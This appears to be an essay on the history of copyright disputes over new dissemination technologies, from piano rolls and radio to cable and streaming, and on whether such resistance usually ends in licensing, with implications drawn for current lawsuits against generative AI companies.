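# Why Resistance to New Technologies Often Ends in Licensing, and What That Implies for Opposition to AI

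## What does it mean for resistance to end in licensing?

Copyright is the legal right to control copying and certain other uses of a creative work. Since the late nineteenth century, owners of copyrights in music, film and text have objected to many machines and services that spread their work without their permission, including the player piano, radio, cable television, the video recorder and the file-sharing service Napster. In several of these disputes, the owners first tried to stop the technology, and some years later they were collecting money for its use by selling permission, which lawyers call a license.

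Generative AI has revived interest in the old cases. *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up* (Rosenblatt and Singer, 2026) reports that copyright owners had filed more than 90 lawsuits against generative AI companies by April 2026. People looking for a way to resolve those suits often start from the earlier disputes. *From Player Piano to Generative AI* (Lind and Holz, 2026), for example, recommends carefully considering voluntary and collective licensing for the works that AI developers copy.

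In *Copyright's Communications Policy*, the legal scholar Wu (2004) describes a century of fights between incumbents, the firms or trades whose income a new technology threatens, and challengers, the firms that bring the technology to market. In his account, an incumbent can try to eliminate the challenger, for instance by refusing it the songs or programs it needs. Or it can co-opt the challenger, letting it sell its cheaper or better product in return for a share of the proceeds, which Wu likens to a tax. The claim to be tested is that incumbents usually try to eliminate the challenger first and eventually accept payment instead.

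Writers differ in how confidently they make this claim. Peters (2025), the general counsel of a record label, thinks in *The Past is Prologue* that a resolution "is inevitable" after the early disputes subside, because almost everyone loves music and there is money in supplying it. Wu calls special statutory schemes, most of them licenses at a fixed price, the "usual but not invariable" result. One counterexample would disprove Peters's claim, but testing Wu's requires counting how often disputes end that way. A resolution also need not involve payment. Peters opens with a judge's remark that time and market forces often bring competing interests into balance. The remark comes from a 2004 ruling in favor of Grokster, a file-sharing company, which the Supreme Court overturned the following year.

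### Suing, lobbying and selling permission

An incumbent has three main responses to a challenger. It can litigate, which means asking a court to stop or penalize a use. It can lobby, which means asking lawmakers or regulators for a rule. Or it can license, which means selling permission for the use.

An incumbent can do these things at the same time rather than in order. In 1906 American sheet-music publishers were pressing Congress for a new copyright bill while also preparing a test case against a maker of piano rolls. A lawsuit also doesn't prove that the plaintiff wants the technology gone. In 1990 the songwriter Sammy Cahn and several music publishers sued Sony to block the sale of digital tape recorders. According to Peters, they objected because record companies and manufacturers had struck a deal that included no royalty for songwriters. The suit ended when all sides agreed to support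 a law that included one. The first half of the claim, that incumbents "try to stop" a technology, is therefore hard to observe directly, because what they ask a judge for can be quite different from what they would accept.

### What a copyright owner controls

Suppose Dora writes the words and melody of a song, "The Ferry Home," and a small record label pays a singer to record it. American law treats the result as two works. Dora owns the copyright in the composition, and the label owns the copyright in the recording. Broadly, each copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy the work, sell copies, adapt it and perform it in public, and everyone else needs permission. There are odd gaps in these rights. For example, the legal scholar Noti-Victor explains in *Copyright's Law of Dissemination* that an AM or FM radio station that plays the song owes money for the composition but not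 for the recording.

Suppose a website offers the recording for download without asking anyone. This is infringement, which means using a work in a way the law reserves to the owner, without permission or a legal exception. Dora and the label can sue for money and for an injunction, a court order to stop. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, an infringer owes either the owner's actual losses plus the infringer's additional profits, or statutory damages, which a court may award without proof of actual loss. Peters gives the range as $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A company might not worry about that for one song, but for 10,000 works the minimum is $7.5 million and the maximum for willful copying is $1.5 billion.

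The website's lawyers would probably try fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. Noti-Victor finds that judges rely heavily on whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose or a different character. A comedian's parody of "The Ferry Home" would have a good chance. Google won on this ground after scanning whole books for a search tool that displayed only snippets. Free downloads of the entire recording would have almost no chance, because they replace sales.

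Dora can try to stop the use if it isn't fair, but if it is fair, she can't object and gets nothing. Ginsburg, in *Fair Use for Free, or Permitted-but-Paid?*, calls this an on/off switch and argues that it distorts judges' decisions in both directions. A judge who sees a useful new technology may exaggerate how transformative it is, since the alternative is to let an owner block it. A judge who worries about unpaid authors may play down the public benefit. Ginsburg would put many new ways of distributing existing works into a middle category, "permitted but paid", and notes that the United States is unusual in relying so much on the switch. European Union states, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have lists of specific exceptions, many of which require payment.

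### Vetoes and prices

Legal theory has standard terms for that middle ground. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) separated who holds a right from how the state protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, someone may take the right without the holder's agreement by paying a value the state determines, even if the holder would have asked for more. A third rule, inalienability, forbids a sale even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

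They observed that most rights are mixed. A homeowner can turn down an ordinary buyer but not a government that takes the house for public use and pays for it. Dora can likewise refuse to let anyone make the first recording of her song, but once a recording is out, any singer may record a cover version by paying a regulated fee.

The remedies described above determine which rule an owner has. An injunction gives her a veto. If a judge refuses the injunction and awards only money, the infringer has in effect bought the use at a price the court chose. But statutory damages far above any plausible fee can deter a company about as well as an injunction.

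The arrangements that have settled technology disputes fall at different points between a full veto and no right at all. An ordinary negotiated license is at the veto end, because the owner can refuse. A compulsory license is a liability rule, which means the law requires the owner to permit use by anyone who pays a set or regulated price. For internet radio services that don't let the listener choose the song, the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets the price for recordings every five years. It tries to set the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on.

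A levy leaves the owner with even less control, because it removes both the veto and the link between a particular use and a particular payment. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which came out of the dispute over digital tape, required manufacturers to pay 2 percent of the price of each recorder and 3 percent of the price of blank media into a fund for rights owners. In return, the manufacturers and their customers got immunity from suits over home copying. Nobody has to find out whether a particular buyer ever copied "The Ferry Home."

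Blanket licenses are harder to classify, because the term describes how much a license covers, not whether the owner consented. One fee buys the use of every work in a catalog. Collecting societies license many owners' works together and divide the money among them. Two American societies for songwriters, ASCAP and BMI, sell blanket licenses to radio stations and restaurants. After antitrust investigations, both accepted court decrees that require them to license anyone who asks and let a federal court set the price if talks fail. Noti-Victor treats the result as effectively a compulsory license. Two other societies, SESAC and Global Music Rights, sell stations much the same product but are not subject to the decrees and have kept much more freedom over price.

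Accepting payment is a choice when an owner signs a negotiated license, but an owner who cashes a compulsory royalty check may still want the technology gone and have no legal way to act on that wish.

### Permission from an owner, permission from a government

"License" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first in debates about AI. An American radio station needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission to broadcast at all, and permission from songwriters, usually through collecting societies, to play their songs. People call both of these licenses, but "government permit" is a clearer name for the Commission's approval. A public authority issues such a permit for public reasons, such as keeping stations from interfering with one another, and the people whose livelihood the technology threatens receive no money from the permit itself.

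A rule that AI developers must get official approval before releasing a model would create a government permit. People who campaigned for the rule out of concern for safety would have obtained a restriction, which is a different outcome from the one music publishers reached with radio, even if both are called "licensing." Compulsory licenses belong with the publishers' kind, even though a legislature creates them, because they permit the use of an owner's work and the money goes to owners.

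### Five endings

A dispute between an incumbent and a challenger can end in four ways or remain unresolved. The examples are all American, and most come from Noti-Victor.

| Ending | Can the owner refuse? | Who sets the price? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated license | Yes | The two sides | Record labels and on-demand streaming services such as Spotify |
| Compulsory license or levy | No | Congress, a public board or a court | Cable systems that relay broadcast television, from 1976 |
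| Free use | No | Nobody; the price is zero | Home recording of television, after a 1984 Supreme Court ruling |
| Suppression of the challenger | Yes, and the courts back the refusal | There is no sale | Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet until courts stopped it in 2014 |
| Continued conflict | Still in dispute | Still in dispute | Payment to record labels for AM and FM airplay |

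Only a negotiated license, a compulsory license or a levy counts in favor of the claim. If we also counted every case where the technology stays in use and the incumbent comes to tolerate it, paid or not, nearly any technology that survives would confirm the claim, and we would learn very little from it.

Some cases are hard to classify. Radio stations pay songwriters for AM and FM airplay but not record labels, which have repeatedly backed bills in Congress to require payment and lost each time. Because stations still use the recordings for free, that example could reasonably go two rows higher. Cable television changed rows over time. Supreme Court decisions in 1968 and 1974 let cable systems relay broadcasts without paying, and Congress then imposed a fee.

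YouTube is even harder to classify. It pays music owners under agreements, which looks like negotiated licensing, but the owners regard the terms as take-it-or-leave-it. Rosenblatt and Singer argue that American law does not oblige YouTube to pay for music on its regular free service, and that it pays because it needs the owners' help to identify songs and earn more from advertising. Cases of suppression can also be hard to identify, because a court can close a company while its technology remains in use under license elsewhere, as happened with online music after Napster.

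### A hypothesis with a doubtful sample

The idea that resistance ends in licensing is a hypothesis, and the famous cases may be a biased sample for testing it. In some of the most systematic work, Rosenblatt and Singer measured how long US copyright law took to settle around six music technologies. The times ranged from 8 years for services that host users' uploads to 71 years for radio. Rosenblatt and Singer caution against drawing conclusions from so few data points.

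Their list is also hard to use as evidence about licensing, which was not its purpose. It begins each case when a technology becomes a mass medium for music, so it leaves out any technology that owners managed to stop before then. It ends each case at the last significant statute or court decision, which need not be a license. For home taping, that decision was the 1984 ruling that protected Sony's video recorder. For user uploads, it was a 2013 ruling that YouTube qualified for a legal shield against liability for what its users post.

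How often resistance appears to end in licensing depends on which cases are chosen. *Generative AI* (Samuelson, 2025), a keynote talk on copyright politics, draws its lessons from photocopying, home taping, the internet and mass digitization. Two of the best-known American disputes in those areas, over home video recording and Google's book scanning, ended in free use. Someone who reasons from that list will expect payment less often than someone who starts with piano rolls, radio and cable.

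Nearly all the familiar examples also come from copyright, where the incumbent already has a right it could sell or can plausibly ask Congress for one, so they can't show what happens to a trade that has no such right.

To be usable, the claim that resistance ends in licensing also needs a cutoff date, with disputes still open on that date scored as unresolved. If settlement can take 71 years, without a cutoff a believer can say of any open dispute that the license hasn't arrived yet, and no evidence could count against the claim.

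## Why would rivals fight first and settle later?

When a dispute ends in payment, its early years look wasteful, because both sides could have agreed on a fee at the start and kept the money they spent on lawyers and lobbyists. Wu explains the delay with a model that assumes inventors keep finding cheaper or better ways to deliver songs, films and books, and that an incumbent can sometimes persuade government to protect it but can't count on doing so.

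### A cheaper rival and an unpredictable government

In Wu's model, an incumbent industry sells works at a price that reflects its costs, and a challenger arrives with lower costs. Some of the advantage may be technical. Broadcasting, for instance, reached listeners more cheaply, and Wu treats better quality as equivalent to lower cost. Some may come from not paying for the works, either because the law doesn't yet cover the new use or because the challenger can evade the law. The model combines both kinds of advantage in the same supply curve, so it predicts a fight in either case but doesn't show whether the challenger is more efficient or just isn't paying for works that the incumbent has to pay for.

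Suppose the incumbent can deliver a song for $1.00 and the challenger can do it for 60 cents. If the incumbent raises the challenger's costs by 50 cents, perhaps by withholding songs or through drawn-out lawsuits, the challenger has to charge $1.10 and loses its customers. Wu compares this to winning a tariff or an import ban against a foreign competitor. If the incumbent instead collects a fee of 30 cents a song, the challenger can still sell at 90 cents, and the incumbent takes three-quarters of the challenger's 40-cent advantage. Incumbents can protect themselves in some ways without the law, such as by scrambling a broadcast signal, but in Wu's model, raising a challenger's costs and collecting a fee from it both depend on government help.

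Both sides therefore spend money on persuasion. The incumbent pays for lawsuits and lobbying. The challenger uses some of the profit from its cheaper method to defend against those lawsuits, file antitrust complaints, or find better ways to evade enforcement.

Wu thinks rivals would settle quickly if they knew what government would do, or even the odds. Lawyers can estimate the odds for an ordinary traffic accident from thousands of similar cases. But by Wu's count, the twentieth century produced at most about one major new dissemination technology per decade, so there was little to compare each one with. Courts, Congress, antitrust law and the Federal Communications Commission could also push toward different outcomes, and nobody could be sure that enforcement would work even if the incumbent won.

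Wu doesn't conclude that the spending is wasted. A government that always decided quickly and predictably could pick the wrong technology, and a long contest may give the better one time to win. This argument holds only if the contest tends to reward better technology rather than better lobbying, which Wu presents only as a possibility.

### When a settlement is possible

Wu cites Richard Posner's textbook *Economic Analysis of Law* for the link between disagreement and delay. To derive the standard condition, suppose an owner sues a challenger over a stake of 100, and a trial would cost each side 10. The owner puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while the challenger puts the owner's chance at 0.3.

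The owner expects a trial to bring in 60 minus 10, so it won't accept less than 50. The challenger expects to lose 30 plus 10, so it won't pay more than 40. No price satisfies both. In general, a deal is possible when

(owner's estimate − challenger's estimate) × stake < combined legal costs.

Here the left side is 30 and the right side is 20, so they go to court.

Now suppose an early ruling leads both sides to put the owner's chance of winning at 0.5. The owner will accept anything above 40 and the challenger will pay anything below 60, so they can settle in between. The outcome is still completely uncertain, but the two sides now agree on the odds. They couldn't settle before because each was more optimistic than the other about its own case.

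The ruling also doesn't need to favor the owner to make a deal possible, as long as it leads both sides to agree about the odds. Those odds then mostly determine the price. If both estimates moved to 0.2, a deal between 10 and 30 would be possible, and if both moved to 0.8, the range would be 70 to 90.

Larger stakes make settlement harder. With a stake of 100 and combined legal costs of 20, the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning can differ by up to 0.2 and they can still settle. With a stake of 1,000 and the same costs, a difference of more than 0.02 is enough to prevent a deal. Legal costs rise with the stakes, but probably not in proportion, so I expect an industry-wide dispute to be harder to settle than a dispute over one song.

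If both sides expect the owner to win nothing in court, the owner has no reason to sue and the challenger has no reason to pay. But the owner can then go to Congress, and both sides have to guess what Congress will do. This is roughly what happened after the Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that piano rolls weren't copies of sheet music. Congress created a compulsory license the next year.

Patents provide some evidence for the timing prediction. *Negotiating for the Market* (Gans 2014) reviews research by Gans, Hsu and Stern, which found that startups' licensing deals became much more frequent once their patent rights were clear. Patent deals usually involve two firms and one government office, though, so this is a simpler setting than the ones Wu describes.

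### When an owner would rather refuse

The settlement condition assumes that the challenger loses exactly what the owner gains. That's true of damages, but the owner can gain more from an injunction than the challenger loses.

An incumbent might earn 100 with the market to itself and 60 beside a rival, before any license fee, so letting the rival in costs it 40. The incumbent will refuse if the rival can pay at most 30, but if the rival can pay 50, any fee between 40 and 50 leaves both better off. An incumbent with a veto should therefore grant a license only when the two firms would earn more together than the incumbent would alone. The rival that can pay 50 probably reaches people who weren't buying before, while the one that can pay only 30 mostly sells to the incumbent's existing customers at a lower price.

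This fills a gap in Wu's model, which describes elimination and co-option but not when an incumbent would prefer each. It also means a clear ruling won't always produce a license. An incumbent that has just won an injunction against the weaker rival has already paid its lawyers and will still turn down an offer of 30.

The reasoning comes from economic work on patents. As Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) summarize it, Gilbert and Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist has an incentive to patent new technologies itself if doing so costs less than the profit it would lose to a new competitor. It may then leave the patents unused and unlicensed. In the example, the incumbent would pay up to 40 for a patent worth only 30 to the rival.

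Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this result depends on assuming that firms can't resell patents. If they can, the more efficient inventor wins the race and one firm then buys the other's patent. The market still ends up with a single producer, but there is no particular reason to expect the incumbent to be the buyer.

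In *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, Gans and Stern (2000) call it natural for a successful newcomer to license its invention to the incumbent or sell out to it, because a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined. In the weaker-rival example above, the incumbent earns 60 and the newcomer 30 if they compete, while a monopoly earns 100. The incumbent could pay the newcomer 35 to stay out and keep 65, leaving both better off.

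When a monopoly is worth 100 and competition is worth 90, we should expect a license if the newcomer owns the right and a refusal if the incumbent does. A newcomer with its own patent can enter the market without a deal, so the deal prevents competition. In a copyright dispute where the newcomer needs the incumbent's songs to enter, a deal creates competition, so licensing is not the natural outcome on these numbers. A high fee on every copy makes a license more attractive, though, because it keeps the rival's price up and protects some of the incumbent's sales.

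Even for patents, the prediction doesn't always hold. Gans lists Apple, Google and Facebook among the firms that chose to compete rather than cooperate with incumbents. He argues that the costs of negotiating would usually delay a deal rather than prevent it. His explanation is that firms learn from bringing a product to market, which can help them invent the next one. A startup that licenses its invention gives up some of that experience, and in some cases the startup and the incumbent are jointly better off competing. Copyright owners might similarly worry that a service they grant a license to today will later control their access to customers, but Gans's model isn't about copyright.

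### Does it help to ask for money?

An incumbent's odds in court may depend on what it wants from the new technology. In *Copyright and control over new technologies of dissemination* (2001), Ginsburg argues that courts decline to find infringement when copyright owners seek to eliminate a new kind of dissemination that the judges don't consider harmful to the owners. Courts and Congress are more favorable when owners want to participate and be paid. If she is right, an incumbent improves its odds by offering a license before it sues.

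Wu interprets the period from 1900 to 1976 differently, arguing that judges were reluctant to give incumbents any right they could use against a technologically advanced rival. If an owner asked a new industry only for money, Ginsburg would expect the owner to do fairly well in court, while Wu would still expect judges to hesitate.

The federal judge McKeown (2010) reviews the main Supreme Court cases in *Happy Birthday Statute of Anne*, but I don't think they settle the question. Makers of piano rolls won in 1908, and cable systems won in 1968 and 1974, as Wu would expect. But in 1911 the Court ruled for the publisher of the novel *Ben Hur* against Kalem, which had filmed the story without permission. The statute gave authors the right to dramatize their works and didn't mention film, so the Court could easily have ruled the other way. In 1917 it ruled for ASCAP, which wanted fees from a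 hotel and a restaurant that had live music. That fits Ginsburg's theory, but live music isn't a new technology, so the case is little help in testing Wu's.

It's also hard to know what the owners wanted. Kalem settled for $25,000, but that doesn't show whether the publisher would have preferred to keep the film out of theaters. If we infer owners' aims from the results, Ginsburg's theory will always seem to fit. To test it, we'd need evidence of what owners offered or demanded before the ruling.

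In *The Exclusive Right to Their Writings*, Ginsburg (2002) accepts free uses and compulsory licenses as necessary but maintains that owners' control, and not only payment, is still very much a part of American copyright.

Benkler (2002), in *Exclusive Rights in Information and Mobile Wireless Mass Media*, doubts that any single principle explains these outcomes. He observes that they range from full control to no right at all, and that the result is often a compulsory license with terms set by "political jockeying". He also thinks owners fight each new technology afresh because they hope to win a higher fee from an opponent weaker than the established broadcasters. Unlike the other theories, this predicts that a newcomer will pay more than an established business for a similar use. American radio fits the prediction, since internet stations pay for recordings and AM and FM stations don't.

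### Who gets to bargain

The examples above treat the incumbent as one firm, but a radio station faces thousands of songwriters and publishers and can't negotiate with each of them.

Merges (1996) argues in *Contracting into liability rules* that businesses can solve this problem themselves. Firms that repeatedly need one another's rights have a reason to build an organization that lowers the cost of exchanging them. His examples include ASCAP and BMI in music and patent pools in the automobile and aircraft industries. These organizations adopt rules for valuing each member's rights and make owners easier to find. Merges thinks strong rights encourage firms to build them, because nobody can use the work just by paying a price set by law. He therefore opposed a compulsory license for the digital material that multimedia producers needed in the 1990s.

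The legal scholar Mark Lemley replied in *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (2012) that parties can also bargain around a price the law has set badly. *Super-Statutory Contracting* describes such deals in copyright, in which owners subject to statutory licenses negotiated for more protection than the law gave them. *The Winding Stream* (2010) adds that a compulsory license can help the two sides bargain by forcing them to exchange information about how much they value the right.

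I find Lemley's side somewhat more persuasive on whether a deal can happen, though a veto still greatly affects the price. ASCAP is also an awkward example for Merges, because the antitrust decree described earlier now requires it to license anyone who asks.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) suggests a less friendly view of such organizations. Suppose a new law would transfer $100 million a year from 50 million listeners to five publishers, and lobbying for it costs $5 million. Each publisher would gain $20 million a year, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Each listener would lose $2 a year, too little to justify spending an afternoon opposing the law. Large groups also have a free-rider problem, since a member who contributes nothing still benefits if the others succeed. Small groups with a lot at stake per member therefore organize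 more easily.

A collecting society can both reduce the cost of licensing, as Merges would say, and increase bargaining power, as someone following Olson would say. Olson's theory is better at explaining why listeners lose than at predicting who wins a dispute between publishers and broadcasters, since both groups are small and well organized.

*Digital Copyright* (Litman, 2001) describes how Congress has largely relied on the affected industries to negotiate copyright statutes among themselves since the early twentieth century, and how the results favor whoever took part. Film companies, for example, weren't invited to the conferences that began in 1905 and didn't attend the later hearings in Congress. After Kalem lost in 1911, they asked for an amendment to limit their liability. They then negotiated privately with the theater industry, which had objected, and Congress passed the resulting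 deal in 1912. The deal disadvantaged writers of nondramatic works, who hadn't been part of the talks.

An industry that doesn't exist yet can't take part either. In Litman's account, the negotiators behind the 1976 Copyright Act gave owners broad rights that covered future uses, and gave each user group that took part a narrow exception. A technology invented later would therefore tend to start out needing permission. This problem differs from Olson's because it affects even very concentrated industries.

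The public does badly for both reasons. During negotiations over the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a Senate staffer proposed a limited right for people to browse the internet at home. Copyright owners were unenthusiastic, and so were internet providers, who cared mainly about their own immunity.

Bar and restaurant owners are a partial counterexample. They are numerous and scattered, and they had spent decades losing lawsuits over playing the radio for customers. In 1998 they threatened to block a bill to extend copyright terms unless they got a broader exemption, and they got it. Their ability to block something the other side badly wanted seems to have mattered more than the size of their group.

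Litman and Ginsburg are longtime collaborators, but they disagree about how much of this is a problem. Litman writes that Ginsburg sincerely believes stronger copyright protection would make everyone better off, and that her own idea of the public good is very different from Ginsburg's.

### What the theories predict

These accounts lead to several predictions that the historical cases could contradict:

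- Deals should follow soon after a ruling or statute that brings the two sides' expectations together, even if it favors the challenger. Long fights after the law has become clear would count against this.
- An incumbent with a veto should refuse a challenger that mostly takes its existing customers, and license one that brings in enough new revenue.
- An incumbent that loses in court should turn to Congress if it has a realistic chance there. If it has no prospect of help from any part of government, it shouldn't expect to be paid.
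- Owners who offered a license before suing should do better in court than owners who wanted a shutdown, at least where the harm to their sales is unclear.
- Owners who deal with the same users repeatedly should form collecting societies. If Merges is right, they should do so more often when their rights are strong and no compulsory license exists.
- Groups that help to negotiate a statute, or can block it, should get better terms than groups that can do neither.

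Merges's theory and the joint-profit condition can make conflicting predictions. Suppose a well-organized group of owners has a secure veto and plenty of experience with licensing, and a new service would mostly replace its existing sales. Merges's theory gives us reason to expect a license, because the owners know how to arrange one at low cost. The joint-profit condition predicts a refusal, because low licensing costs don't help if the service can't pay enough to cover the owners' lost sales.

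## How did music publishers come to be paid for piano rolls and radio?

American music publishers had their first long dispute over a new technology with the makers of player pianos. The publishers lost in the Supreme Court, and Congress then gave them the right to a fee. It's much less clear that anyone was trying to stop the machines, because the largest maker of player pianos paid for the publishers' lawsuit.

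### Songs on punched paper

A player piano runs on air pressure. A long roll of paper with holes in it moves over a bar with a row of openings, each leading to a device that sounds one note. The paper seals each opening until a hole passes over it, letting in air and sounding the note. A roll maker could work out where to put the holes from the sheet music, copy another company's roll, or attach a recording device to a piano while someone played it.

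Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos in 1902, and manufacturers made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls that year, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (Day, 1908). Phonograph records raised the same legal question. Wu reports that companies had sold 2.8 million of them by 1899.

In the first lawsuit over piano rolls, a roll company sided with the songwriter. The Automatic Music Paper Company had paid Harry Kennedy in 1882 for permission to put his song "Cradle's Empty, Baby's Gone" on a roll, according to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), which draws on the court file. Leo's commentary on the case adds that the license was exclusive. When the inventor John McTammany made his own roll of the song, Kennedy and the company sued him together. They lost in 1888 because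 the judge considered the roll part of a machine, not a copy of the sheet music. In 1901 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the same conclusion about songs on wax phonograph cylinders.

In this dispute, a license came six years before the first ruling, when no clear precedent required one. Mostly IP History leaves the company's motive open. The company may have thought it owed the money, or it may have hoped to establish a right it could later use against competitors.

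### What did the composers want?

In 1906 Congress held hearings on a bill that would have given composers full control over mechanical recordings of their songs. The march composer John Philip Sousa testified that talking machines would ruin the country's musical development. He said that young people used to sing together on summer evenings, and now one heard only "these infernal machines". He predicted that evolution would remove the human vocal cords, as it had removed the tail.

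In 1899 Edwin Ashdown of the Music Publishers Association in England told a House of Lords committee that his members didn't want to prohibit piano rolls and records, only to collect a royalty on each copy. A later model letter for composers to send to Congress complained that the phonograph and piano-roll companies used their work without paying "one single, solitary penny".

Copyhype (2011), a blog post that quotes Ashdown, argues that copyright owners were never afraid of the technology and only wanted their share. That's too generous to Sousa. Ashdown also had a reason to sound moderate, because he was asking legislators for a new right. The contracts American publishers signed are better evidence than his statements, because they were binding.

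### Aeolian's contracts

The Automatic Music Paper Company had merged into the Aeolian Company of New York, which by 1902 was the biggest manufacturer of mechanical instruments in North America. *Punched Holes* (Paul, 2024) reports that American publishers had talked for several years about suing roll makers, but none went ahead until an Aeolian representative offered the company's support. Aeolian's president, William Tremaine, said publicly that he would gladly pay composers and publishers if his competitors did the same.

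Tremaine didn't mention that Aeolian had secretly signed contracts with several publishers. For 35 years, Aeolian would pay each publisher 10 percent on every roll sold in return for the exclusive right to make rolls from that publisher's catalog.

In 1902 no statute or court decision gave publishers any control over rolls, but Aeolian was betting that a court or Congress would create this exclusive right. That June a Boston publisher, White-Smith, sued the Apollo Company, which sold the player pianos of Aeolian's main competitor. The suit concerned rolls of two songs by Adam Geibel, "Kentucky Babe" and "Little Cotton Dolly". By 1906 Aeolian had spent $50,000 on legal fees, which Mostly IP History converts to more than $1.2 million in 2018 money.

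If White-Smith had won, every publisher with an Aeolian contract could have stopped other companies from making rolls of its songs. Aeolian's rolls worked only on Aeolian's machines, so someone who owned an Apollo would have had far less to play. Most buyers would presumably have chosen an Aeolian.

This was a fight among roll makers at least as much as one between publishers and a new technology. The publishers had already accepted payment from one roll maker, and the veto they wanted would have shut out the others. The publishers may also have had little to fear from rolls. White-Smith paid Geibel royalties on 51,335 copies of "Kentucky Babe" and sold some 30,000 more in an arrangement that earned him nothing. Paul concludes from the trial testimony that rolls stimulated demand for sheet music, as the roll makers had said.

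### The Supreme Court and the two-cent license

White-Smith lost in the trial court in 1905, on appeal in 1906 and in the Supreme Court in 1908. Justice Day adopted one expert's definition of a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most witnesses agreed that even skilled roll makers couldn't read a roll as music, so under that definition a roll wasn't a copy.

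Day had two further reasons. Congress had amended the copyright law several times since the earlier rulings without mentioning mechanical music, which suggested that it accepted those rulings. And the Berne Convention of 1886, an international copyright treaty, expressly allowed people to make mechanical instruments that played protected tunes. A broad reading of American law would therefore have given foreign composers a right in the United States that Americans didn't have abroad. Day acknowledged that the roll makers were using songs without paying for them, but thought that was a matter for Congress.

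Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reluctantly agreed with the ruling. In a separate opinion, he wrote that copyright protects a particular arrangement of sounds or words. He thought that, on principle, anything that mechanically reproduces the arrangement should count as a copy, and that Congress should change the statute if it was too narrow for that.

Congress was already working on a bill to change the law, but many of Aeolian's competitors had come to the 1906 hearings to argue that it would give the company a monopoly. An inventor named Howlett Davis described the alleged alliance as "a complete monopolistic octopus", with Aeolian as the head and the composers as the suckers. The lawyer Nathan Burkan replied for Aeolian's side in a pamphlet. He conceded that Aeolian had contracts with many of the major publishers but pointed out that they didn't cover all popular music and excluded phonograph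 records.

The opponents objected to letting copyright owners refuse permission to record a song, and Congress could remove that power and still pay composers. Under the Copyright Act of 1909, the owner of a song controlled only the first mechanical recording. After that, anyone could make a roll or record of it by paying the owner two cents a copy. Aeolian could still make rolls from its publishers' catalogs, but once a recording of a song was out, any competitor could use the song too.

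Wu explains the deal mainly by what each side had learned. After the 1908 ruling, publishers saw that they were unlikely to get a full right from anyone, while roll and record makers still worried that Congress might grant one. That seems right, but Wu treats the charges against Aeolian mostly as colorful rhetoric, though they explain much of why a full right had become so unlikely. Aeolian did have exclusive contracts, even if the talk of octopuses and international syndicates was wild. Paul concludes that Congress denied Aeolian its monopoly, and Picker (2013), in *Copyright and Technology*, likewise describes the compulsory license as a way to address a possible Aeolian monopoly and let competitors in.

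The publishers probably accepted much less money per roll. An Aeolian contract would have paid 10 cents on a roll that sold for $1, five times the new statutory fee. The two payments would have been equal only on a roll that sold for 20 cents.

Inflation then greatly reduced the fee's value. Congress had written two cents into the statute with no way to adjust it, and the rate stayed there until 1978, when the 1976 Copyright Act took effect and raised it to 2.75 cents. The official US consumer price index starts in 1913 and had risen about sixfold by 1977, so a fee that kept up with prices would have been around 12 cents. The rate never caught up. According to Wu, it was 8.5 cents a song in 2004, or 1.65 cents a minute for long songs. Keeping up with prices since 1913 would have required about 38 cents a song.

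Owners couldn't bargain for more than two cents, because a record company that disliked an owner's price could always use the compulsory license. Yet according to Wu, composers' representatives didn't ask Congress to abolish the license in the 1976 revision, and by the 1990s they were defending it. The only change anyone pushed for was an adjustable fee. Composers apparently minded the fixed price more than being unable to refuse permission, though they may also have thought repeal was hopeless.

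### Songwriters who liked radio

Commercial radio arrived in the early 1920s, and songwriters and publishers wanted it to succeed. E. C. Mills, who represented music publishers, told Congress that he was a radio fan and that the invention would make wars impossible. Because nobody had yet worked out how radio would make money, the Music Publishers Association recommended in 1923 letting stations broadcast its members' music for free, but reserved the right to charge later.

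Radio also raised a different legal question, which was whether a broadcast counted as a public performance. In 1897, Congress had given composers control over public performances of their music. Early stations mostly broadcast live music, so nobody needed to decide what counted as a copy.

They also had an organization ready to collect. The story goes that in 1913 the composer Victor Herbert was dining at Shanley's, a New York restaurant, when its orchestra played one of his songs. The owner told him that he owed nothing because customers didn't pay to hear the music. The next year Herbert helped found the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), with 170 composers and authors and 22 publishers, and they sued the restaurant. Holmes wrote the Supreme Court's 1917 opinion in their favor. He reasoned that a restaurant isn't a charity, so if it hires musicians it must expect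 to profit from them, whether or not it charges at the door.

A radio station that gives its programs away is in much the same position. ASCAP offered stations blanket licenses, at first for little or no money, but many stations refused.

In April 1923, 54 broadcasters met at a Chicago hotel and founded the National Association of Broadcasters. Its first priority was to exempt radio from copyright law, and within a year it had a bill in the Senate to do so, but the bill failed. Broadcasters had predicted that paying composers would ruin the industry. Herbert told the senators that the phonograph companies had made practically the same claim a few years earlier.

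The broadcasters and ASCAP also talked, at a conference the Commerce Department called in 1925. They agreed that broadcasting couldn't continue unless stations could get music on fair and permanent terms, but not on what those terms should be. Wu thinks neither would settle because each still hoped for total victory, the broadcasters in Congress and ASCAP in the courts.

ASCAP's test case was against WLW, a Cincinnati station that had broadcast the song "Dreamy Melody" without a license. In *Remick*, the 1925 ruling named after the song's publisher, a federal appeals court found that a broadcast was a public performance for profit. It reasoned that the performer was addressing "a great, though unseen and widely scattered, audience". The station had asked the judges to leave radio to Congress, as the Supreme Court had done with piano rolls. The judges agreed that Congress might well want to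 legislate but decided they had to apply the existing statute in the meantime.

Other courts followed, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. By 1931 the stations had few options left, and most began paying for blanket licenses.

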